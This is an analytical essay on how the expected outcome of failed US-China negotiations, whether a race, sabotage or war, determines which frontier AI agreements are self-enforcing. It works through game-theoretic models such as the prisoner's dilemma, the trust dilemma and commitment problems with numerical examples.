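# How Expected Behaviour After Failed Talks Decides Which Frontier AI Agreements Are Credible

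## What makes an AI agreement between rivals believable

In an international agreement on frontier AI, governments accept limits on the most capable AI systems, or on the training and research that produce the next ones. Supporters fear that unrestrained development could lead to humans losing control of AI, terrorists using it to build weapons, or war between the countries competing to build it. The United States and China matter most because most frontier development takes place there. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

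Each government would compare a draft agreement with the no-deal outcome, meaning what the countries would do, and what would follow, if talks failed or an agreement collapsed. That might be a faster AI race, sabotage of the other side's data centres, or war. The value a country expects from the no-deal outcome is its fallback (bargaining theorists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point). A government that expects to win a race has a better fallback than one that expects to lose, so it can hold out for better terms.

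### What a deal could limit

The simplest thing to cap is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring by a coalition led by the US and China. These limits are strict, since two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the upper limit. Better algorithms and data can still improve models under a compute cap, so the draft also restricts some research. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

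A capability limit addresses the danger more directly. Governments could, for example, forbid any system that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks above a given level. Finke offers these examples but leans towards compute caps with agreed conditions for raising them, because nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that a determined developer couldn't get round.

Governments could also regulate deployment, the release of a finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes a rule under which developers would test how much each new frontier model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and could deploy it widely only after dealing with any unmanageable risk found in testing. The broadest option is a pause, an agreed halt to advances in capability during which safety research may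 continue.

Whichever agreement the parties choose, they need rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make this division in *How to Catch a GPU* and observe that current proposals rely mostly on controlling hardware. Inspectors can at least count chips, but an institution that can enforce rules on great powers is harder to create.

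### Why no court can enforce it

The International Court of Justice can take up a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction (International Court of Justice, *The Court at a glance*). The United States and China could give that consent in advance by writing it into the treaty. But international courts have no central mechanism for enforcing their judgments and depend on states to comply, according to *The International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court* (Sokol, 2024), a primer for the US Congress. The UN Charter gives the Security Council power to enforce the Court's judgments, but the United States and China can each veto enforcement.

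Economists use the term limited commitment for cases where a party can walk away later and no court or other authority can hold it to its promise. Some theorists trace wars to the same problem. Finke expects that great powers without a technical means of halting each other's development would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and Finke considers it uncertain whether trade between states with and without advanced AI would remain worthwhile. Some researchers propose building enforcement into the chips, so that each signatory holds a key that could shut down the other's data centres. Until that infrastructure exists, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that at every date each party prefers keeping it to what would follow from breaking it.

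### Two moments of failure

Talks can end without a signature, or a signed agreement can collapse. A different test applies at each moment.

Under the participation condition, signing must be worth at least as much to each country as its fallback. Under the compliance condition, keeping the agreement must be worth at least as much to each country as breaking it, at every date after signature. A government can meet the first condition but not the second if it signs because a deal is better than a race, then cheats at the first good opportunity because it does even better when only the other side holds back.

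An agreement can collapse openly, as when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a withdrawal clause that both parties had accepted thirty years earlier. It can also collapse through a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits.

Data centres keep filling with chips during a pause on capability, so a collapse leaves the countries in a different position from when talks began. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) built a scenario in which computing power doubles every six months while both sides pause capability work. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that stayed paused. Two years in, it would need fewer than six. These figures depend on the chosen inputs and are not forecasts, but it is hard to dispute that the catch-up time shrinks as long as chips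 keep arriving. The fallback should therefore be estimated for the day of signature and again for later dates.

### Two ways to describe the temptation to cheat

How hard the compliance condition is to meet depends on what a country would gain by racing while its rival paused. To calculate this, Gan chooses a probability of catastrophe, a cost of development and a value for controlling the future, then works out what each combination of choices is worth to a country. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the numbers below only illustrate the logic. The prisoner's dilemma column shows Gan's baseline, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one country races alone and 40 percent if both race. The trust dilemma column uses the same formulas and changes only the chance of catastrophe if one country races alone, raising it to 40 percent.

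| This country | Its rival | Value to this country: prisoner's dilemma | Value to this country: trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| races | pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| races | races | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| pauses | races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 3.2 and pausing 2.5 if the rival pauses, and racing yields 1.0 and pausing 0.6 if the rival races. So both race and get 1.0 each, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI governance as this kind of dilemma. It argues that no global authority can enforce an agreement, that secret cheating is feasible, and that every actor has an overwhelming incentive to seize the lead once others hold back.

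In the trust dilemma, each side pauses if it is sure that the other will. Racing against a pausing rival yields 2.2, less than the 2.5 from joint restraint. But racing is the best response to a racing rival, so two countries that would both rather pause can race because neither trusts the other to pause. Pausing alone is the worst result in either game, which fits the expectation of Baker and colleagues that states may refuse to limit themselves when they cannot trust others to do the same.

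Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every task, is a trust dilemma. They start from the racing advocates' premise that the first state to build it gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its rivals can no longer resist or punish it. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it finishes. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it would hold a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. These risks make winning alone look much worse than the advocates suppose.

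One of their examples shows how a government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, an outcome it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would stop if it were convinced that the Chinese risk had fallen below 10 percent.

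Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the assumption that states care only about survival and have no taste for dominance. A leader who values supremacy for its own sake, or who thinks his own scientists would keep control, may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if they are right about everyone else. In Gan's formulas, with the other inputs unchanged, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe from racing alone passes 34 percent. Two governments that read the technical evidence differently might therefore be playing different games.

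An agreement's purpose depends on which dilemma the rivals face. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to make cheating less attractive, so the other side must detect and respond to breakouts often enough that a cheat cannot count on the payoff of 3.2. In a trust dilemma, each side already prefers restraint if the other shows it too, so the parties mostly need evidence about each other. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even very imperfect inspection could suffice. They add that a country needs less confidence in its rival as the gap in payoff between joint restraint and joint racing widens.

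That last step is only partly right. In the table's trust dilemma, joint restraint is worth two and a half times as much as joint racing, yet a country should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is at least two in three. This is because a country loses only 0.3 by racing when its rival pauses, but 0.6 by pausing when its rival races. The threshold depends on these two losses, and the loss from cheating can be small even when the shared gain is large. Imperfect inspection may well be enough in a trust dilemma, but the size of the shared danger does not determine how imperfect it can be.

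### Credible threats and promises

No outsider will punish a party that breaks out of the agreement, so the other party has to, and its threat to do so must be believed beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and deterrence during the Cold War, argued that a threat or promise is credible if its maker would want to carry it out when the time came. Much of this field relies on that idea.

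In a pause, each country can threaten to restart if the other cheats. This threat is credible in the prisoner's dilemma above because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by staying paused, and its rival can work that out in advance. A promise to stay paused as long as the other does is not credible on its own, because the country making it would get 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by keeping its word. The promise can become credible if the threat to restart would be carried out quickly enough.

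Promises about how a country will use an advantage are harder to make believable, because its position will have changed by the time it has to keep them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not trample them once its AI made that easy. One idea is to write respect for sovereignty into the specification for an AI system's behaviour, but the paper notes that present training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend. It also warns that being able to make binding commitments about AI could help adversaries coerce the United States. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, find a similar two-sided risk among interacting AI systems, where commitment problems can lead to lost cooperation but also to threats and extortion.

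### Why a worse race cuts both ways

A more frightening no-deal outcome strengthens an agreement in one respect, by making countries more willing to join. In Gan's baseline, where joint racing carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, each country gains 1.5 by moving from a race to a joint pause. If that chance rises to 60 percent and nothing else changes, the value of joint racing drops from 1.0 to 0.4. The gain from a pause grows to 2.1, so each government would accept more inspection and worse terms to get one.

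Suppose one of them cheats. The other country gets 0.4 if it restarts and 0.6 if it stays paused, so it stays paused. The threat to restart, which held the agreement together, is no longer credible, and a government that sees this can cheat without expecting a response. With Gan's other inputs, the threat fails once the risk from joint racing passes about 53 percent. The exact figure matters little, but any model in which racing can become worse than submitting will have such a threshold.

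Once a country would rather hold back than race against a rival it expects to race, "both race" is no longer the natural prediction for failed talks. Each country would prefer to race while the other yields, and each one's fallback depends on which of them people expect to yield. A leader who tells the public that a race would probably kill everyone may win support for a treaty but also persuade the rival government that he would never restart the race. One remedy is to prepare a response that does the country less harm than a full race, such as cutting off chip supplies, because a modest threat deters better than a terrible one if the government would carry out only the modest one.

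A person judging a draft agreement has to start with what the countries would do without a deal, both now and if the agreement later collapsed. Would each country rather sign than face that outcome? Would each still prefer to comply two or three years later, with more chips and perhaps a different government? If one cheated, could the other detect it and respond before the cheater's lead became permanent? Once these questions are answered, it makes sense to ask which clauses would help.

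## Estimate the race that would follow failed talks

Opponents of a pause usually predict that a country that paused alone would lose the race. After a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a one-sided moratorium would greatly help China. It noted that the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount the exchange in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and then ask whether racing is in each country's interest.

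A race is only one possible outcome of failed talks. If governments feared losing control of AI badly enough, one or both might hold back without a treaty, and a treaty would then change much less. Game theorists disagree about when to expect each outcome, mostly because they start from different assumptions. Most of their models leave out sabotage and war.

### The first model: how much safety to give up

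*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build a powerful AI, each deciding how much effort to spend on safety. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model that reproduces the 2016 results as a special case.

Each country has a capability, and its safety level, between 0 and 1, slows it down by the same amount. In the 2016 version the faster country always wins. It then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. If both countries know that the leader is ahead by Δ, they settle on these safety levels:

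- leader: Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1
- laggard: (1 − η) times the leader's level

For bitter rivals (η = 1) with a gap of 0.3, the laggard abandons safety. The leader keeps a safety level of 0.3, the highest it can choose without falling behind, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.1, the chance is 90 percent. Disaster is most likely when the rivals are nearly equal, and this also holds in most later models.

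The 2016 model is too simple for some questions that matter for a treaty. It assigns the same payoff to a disaster as to defeat by a bitter enemy, so it can't represent a government that fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. Its countries also choose their level of safety on a sliding scale, whereas Roussel and colleagues argue that governments really choose between pausing and racing.

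### A model in which countries can pause

Roussel and colleagues give each of two countries that choice. By a pause they mean development with maximum precautions, after which one of the two still builds superintelligence safely. They use five inputs:

- **Δ**, the capability gap, combines the leader's advantages in computing power, research progress and national wealth. It is 0 for equal rivals.
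- **W**, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- **C** is the cost of losing control, which falls on both countries. Winning safely is worth 1, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.
- **s**, the safety level, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racer that wins therefore has a 15 percent chance of losing control.
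- **σ** is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins, so σ really measures how often luck overturns a lead.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a country's capability. The country's chance of winning rises from P to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ. The value of a choice to a country is its chance of winning times s − (1 − s)C, plus its chance of losing times s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C, where s in the second expression is the rival's safety level instead of its own.

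Take equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.2. Racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent. The formulas give these values to one country:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma at C = 0.5 and a trust dilemma at C = 1.5. At C = 2.5, each country pauses whatever the other does.

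Two thresholds mark where the behaviour changes. Above the cooperation threshold, a country pauses if its rival does:

C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Above the unilateral threshold, it pauses even if its rival races:

C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

P is the country's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. For the equal rivals in the table, the cooperation threshold is 0.76 and the unilateral threshold is about 2.16.

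If C is below 0.76, both countries race after failed talks, and an agreement needs enforcement. If C is between 0.76 and 2.16, the agreement needs to provide mutual assurance. Modest assurance can be enough, since at C = 1.5 a country should pause if it sees at least a 30 percent chance that its rival will. If C is above 2.16, each country pauses on its own, and a treaty mainly protects against a later, less worried government.

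### How far the answer moves

Halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes luck matter less. Racing alone then raises the chance of winning to 82 percent, and the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86. Two governments that put C at 1.5 now need enforcement instead of just mutual assurance, and two that put it at 2.5 no longer pause unprompted. No one has measured σ for superintelligence, and a negotiator could reasonably believe either value.

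The other inputs matter too. In the table below, both countries are equal and only the listed values change.

| Inputs | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, racing carries a 15% risk | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 5% risk | 1.21 | 1.70 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 30% risk | 0.29 | 3.06 |

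A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, so a promise to share the benefits of AI would help if the rival believed it. Riskier racing lowers the cooperation threshold but raises the unilateral one, because s represents both risk and speed. A country that takes twice the risk therefore also gains twice the speed. This link is an assumption, and safety work might slow a country much less than it implies.

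Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the surveys asked about advanced AI in general, and the model requires an estimate of the extra danger that comes from hurrying.

C is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how bad a country's leaders believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising. Among other evidence, they cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk that November, and the new government safety institutes. These events show that officials and the public worry more than they did, but not what leaders in Washington or Beijing would give up to avoid the danger.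 C is also measured relative to the value of winning, so it can fall even as fear grows if leaders' expected gains from winning grow faster.

### When one country is ahead

A gap between the two countries lowers the leader's thresholds, because the leader will probably win anyway and gains little from cutting corners, and raises the laggard's. If the gap is wide enough, there is a range of C in which the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard races against it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Their other three outcomes are Preemption, where both race; Trust, where each will pause if the other does; and Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, Trust disappears once Δ passes about 0.12, slightly less than the capability a country gains by racing.

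In Subversion the leader needs no persuading, but the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. Assurances therefore won't change its behaviour, and an agreement has to offer it something or penalise it for racing. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between the two. *Safety Not Guaranteed* offers a more hopeful result, in which a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

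### Why other models disagree

Katzke and Futerman treat subordination to a rival as no better than extinction, which in Roussel's terms means W = 1 and C = 0. With those values, Roussel's formulas have equal rivals race whatever the other does, but Katzke and Futerman expect a trust dilemma. The results differ because a joint pause in Roussel's model only makes the contest safer, and each country still has an even chance of ending up at the other's mercy, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that if neither country builds superintelligence, both stay as secure as they are now.

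Suppose that a joint pause stopped development and that a country that broke it was sure to finish first. With W = 1, breaking it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A country that values today's situation at 0.5 would break the pause unless C exceeded 2.33. A country that values it at 0.85 or more would never break the pause, however small C was. A government that thinks it is slowly losing under the present balance of power might therefore race at a level of risk that a contented government would refuse.

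Katzke and Futerman illustrate their dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each country if both show restraint and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, but their argument requires this order.) With these payoffs, a country should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than one in nine. In Gan's trust dilemma the threshold was two in three, so we can learn little about how much inspection a treaty needs just from knowing that the race is a trust dilemma.

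They also point out that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability. If AI improves gradually, rivals can stay roughly level, so W would be well below 1 and the case for racing would weaken.

**Whether a second racer adds danger.** *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two equal countries racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If one or both countries accelerate, both bear a cost c.

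A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6. With c = 1 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and with c = 2 they are in a trust dilemma. No value of c makes a country hold back while its rival accelerates, because both lose c anyway and joining in improves its odds of being first. Roussel's model has a unilateral threshold because a country that pauses alone might still win, and if it does, it builds safely.

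Abraham and colleagues accept that their game would change if two accelerating countries caused more danger than one. Two hurried projects presumably give two chances of an accident, so the model probably understates the case for holding back alone.

They also let the race run over many rounds, during which countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each country fixes its pace at the start and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. Any extra income that a lone accelerator earns per round then counts nine times. In the example with c = 2, an advantage of only 0.045 a round would break up a joint baseline. Governments whose companies profit from each faster release may therefore find restraint harder than a one-off model suggests. Risks such as misuse and proliferation can also build up over time, and Root (2026) concludes in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies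 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that these cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleakest result, that a larger disaster need not deter a racer at all. In its model, two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it. Let V be the prize, I the investment, π the chance that the AI is safe, and D the harm a disaster does to each country. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The expected harm to a country is the same whichever one deploys, so D doesn't affect the choice, and a country deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π.

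With π = 0.85 and I = 1, each country deploys once the prize passes 1.18. If D = 10, deployment is worth its risks only once the prize passes 2.94. Between those values, a country deploys at an expected loss because letting its rival go first would be worse. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D = 100, the top of the region rises to 18.8 and the bottom stays at 1.18.

In the basic model, a larger D doesn't change when countries deploy. It only makes more of those deployments bad bets, which is why Tan describes the region as growing with the danger. Fear does speed up the race in a variant where each country thinks itself more careful than its rival. If each puts its own chance of safe deployment at 85 percent and its rival's at 80, with D = 10, it deploys once the prize passes 0.59.

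D drops out of the comparison because Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys anyway, and just as dangerously. D would stay in if waiting might lead to a safer deployment or to none at all. Tan makes the same distinction, noting that the RAND model covers the period before a race begins, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate.

Roussel's formulas can reproduce both views. As σ falls towards zero, a country that pauses alone loses almost any chance of winning, as in Tan's race. At σ = 0.05 the unilateral threshold for equal rivals is about 53, so almost no level of fear of disaster would make one of them stop alone. The cooperation threshold at that σ is only 2.17, and for equal rivals with W = 1 and a 15 percent risk it never exceeds 2.33. A government that considers losing control two and a half times as bad as winning is good would therefore keep to a joint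 pause in even the most decisive race, provided it was sure the other side would too. Tan's argument is strong against one-sided restraint but much weaker against an agreement reached early, with good evidence of compliance.

### What the rivals know about each other

Roussel's formulas assume that both countries know how far apart their capabilities are. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which capabilities are public with one in which each country knows only its own. When capabilities are public, rivals relax if they learn that they are far apart but cut corners to win if they learn that they are close.

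Whether openness or secrecy is safer depends on decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead guarantees victory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that openness is more dangerous than secrecy between bitter rivals, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, secrecy becomes safer than openness once decisiveness exceeds 6. Their decisiveness parameter is the inverse of Roussel's σ, so σ = 0.2 corresponds to a decisiveness of 5 and σ = 0.1 to 10, on opposite sides of that threshold. The threshold shifts with enmity and the spread of capabilities, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that an agreement requiring both sides to reveal their capabilities could, if it collapsed, leave close rivals in a more dangerous race than before.

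Secrecy also does harm, because governments race according to what they believe about their rivals. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet factories. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A prediction of what China would do after failed talks should therefore start from what Chinese leaders believe about the AI gap, even if American analysts think those beliefs are wrong.

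### The gap between the United States and China

Roussel and colleagues give no value of Δ for the two countries. The seven-month American lead that Finke uses is a starting point, but it covers only models, while Δ also includes computing power and national wealth. The size of a country's lead could differ across the three, and Roussel and colleagues propose no weights for combining them.

Outsiders can test only the models developers let them use, so their estimates of the lead may miss the most advanced systems in either country. Theft could close the gap quickly. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, from a capable state, noting that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on frontier models while China tries to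 spread AI through its economy. If most of the benefit comes from wide use, a few months' lead in models is worth less and W is smaller.

Even a perfect estimate of the lead in months would need converting into Δ. In Roussel's model, racing against a paused rival adds 0.15 to a country's capability, so the conversion depends on how many months a country would gain by racing while the other paused. If it would gain seven, a seven-month lead equals a Δ of 0.15. The table applies Roussel's formulas to a seven-month American lead, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2.

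| Months gained by racing while the rival pauses | Δ | Both race if C is | Between those values | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.30 | below 0.15 | the United States pauses and China races | above 1.88 |
| 7 | 0.15 | below 1.03 | the United States pauses and China races | above 1.39 |
| 14 | 0.075 | below 1.08 | both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | above 1.58 |

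If C is 1.2, an agreement has to win over China when racing gains seven months, but reassure both sides when racing gains fourteen. The change comes at about nine months. The same measured lead can therefore call for different treaties, and a better estimate of the lead won't settle which one is needed without an estimate of how much a country gains by skipping precautions.

It may seem hard to imagine the United States pausing while China races. Roussel and colleagues concede that they treat each country as a single actor, and that a party facing an election may make choices that harm the country in the long run. Their formulas also assume that both governments value C equally, which may well be untrue.

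In the seven-month case with C = 1.2, failed talks leave the United States with a value of 0.41 and China with 0.335. A joint pause would give them 0.68 and 0.32. China would refuse a pause without concessions, but it would lose only 0.015 by accepting, so a small concession from the United States could change its answer.

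## Estimate the risk of sabotage or war after failed talks

A country that expects to lose the race after failed talks could sabotage its rival's AI projects, bomb the rival's data centres or start a war. Abraham and colleagues list great-power conflict as a risk of accelerating, but neither country in their model can choose to attack. Adding that option changes both countries' fallbacks, because the leader can no longer be sure of finishing the race and the laggard has an alternative to losing it.

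An attack of this kind is preventive, meaning that the attacker strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so forecasters have to explain both why a government would be tempted to attack and what would stop it.

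### Why countries fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys wealth that the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

Suppose two countries dispute benefits worth 100, the winner of a war would take everything, and war would cost each side 10. A country with a 60 percent chance of winning expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and its opponent expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as fighting.

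Two countries may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each may demand at least 60 percent of what is in dispute, and they can't both get it. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

AI makes such disagreements more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest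 danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge their rivals' progress.

Fearon's other main explanation is that the deal may depend on a promise that one side would later have reason to break. This problem would remain even if each side knew exactly how strong the other was. He thought disputes over things that can't be divided were a weaker explanation, because countries can usually compensate each other in some other way.

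### When the rising country can't promise enough

The political scientist Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A rising country and a declining rival would both gain if the rising country could prevent war by promising future concessions. But as the rival declines, it loses power to enforce that promise. If the shift is large and fast enough, the rival does better to fight before it weakens further.

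Suppose 20 of the 100 is available today and 80 later. A war today settles who gets all of it, so the declining country, with its 60 percent chance of winning, still values war at 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits and its chance falls to 20 percent, a later war over the remaining 80 would be worth only 16 − 10 = 6, so its rival can offer 6 and expect it to accept. Today, the rival can hand over at most the 20 available. Peace is therefore worth at most 26 to the declining country, so it attacks, although both countries would have preferred a 60–40 division to war.

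| Declining country's later chance of winning | Most that peace can offer it | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 42 | 50 |
| 20% | 26 | 50 |

Peace survives only if the later chance stays at 50 percent or above. In general, the declining country attacks if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > (1 − p₁) × T

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning now and later, T is today's benefits and L is the later ones. The right-hand side here is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so a fall of more than 10 percentage points is too much. If the later benefits were 180 instead of 80, a fall of about 4.5 points would be too much. Leaders who expect AI to transform the economy believe that nearly all the benefits are still to come, which means they should find even a modest loss of ground alarming.

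The calculation assumes that the rising country will drive the hardest possible bargain later. If it instead gave the declining country everything that peace had saved, the declining country could accept a fall to 25 percent. With a fall to 20 percent, the declining country would get 46 from peace and would still attack.

Moderate damage from war has little effect on whether the declining country attacks. It lowers what that country would get from fighting today, but it also lowers what the country could extract later by threatening to fight, and the two effects cancel. Once the amount it could extract later has fallen to zero, further damage only makes attacking today less attractive. In the example with a fall to 20 percent, attacking stops being worthwhile once the damage to the declining country reaches 40. A nuclear war would surely do more damage than that, so open war between the United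 States and China looks unlikely unless a government believes that its survival is at stake. Limited attacks would do less damage to the attacker. Karl Mueller, who wrote the chapter on preventive attack in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, and smaller or better hidden attacks to be harder.

It isn't obvious which country would attack. If AGI brings a decisive advantage, China is the declining country while the United States leads. But Mueller notes that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology, in which case it would want to spy on American projects rather than damage them. A country that already had AGI might also attack to keep its rivals from catching up.

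### A standoff based on sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang believe that failed talks need not lead to a race. If a state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. They might start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres as a last resort. Each state can foresee this, so none tries. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

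They regard a voluntary halt as implausible, because militaries want the abilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A standoff needs only a shared understanding that sabotage would follow, not lengthy negotiations. However, they don't want the standoff to last for decades. The threat would give each state leverage to demand inspections, and states that wanted the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept them. So in their account, the expectation of attack can lead to an agreement as well as substitute for one.

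The argument works only if a rival would notice the project in time, could stop it without unacceptable losses, and would fear the result enough to take the risk.

### Would the rival notice in time?

A single government project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily detect the compound and that most AI companies are easy targets for spies. Learning what the chips inside a known building are doing is much harder. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, observes that the same computing power can serve many purposes. Satellites also can't detect improvements in algorithms.

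A government would also need to know when to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. He and two RAND colleagues had already raised these objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), soon after the proposal appeared.

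As a partial answer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out in advance which steps would provoke which response, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They speculate that AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only a verdict, which would protect commercial and military secrets. But rivals would have to negotiate both the thresholds and the inspections, so after failed talks they would probably have neither. The standoff would then be least reliable when it had to replace a treaty.

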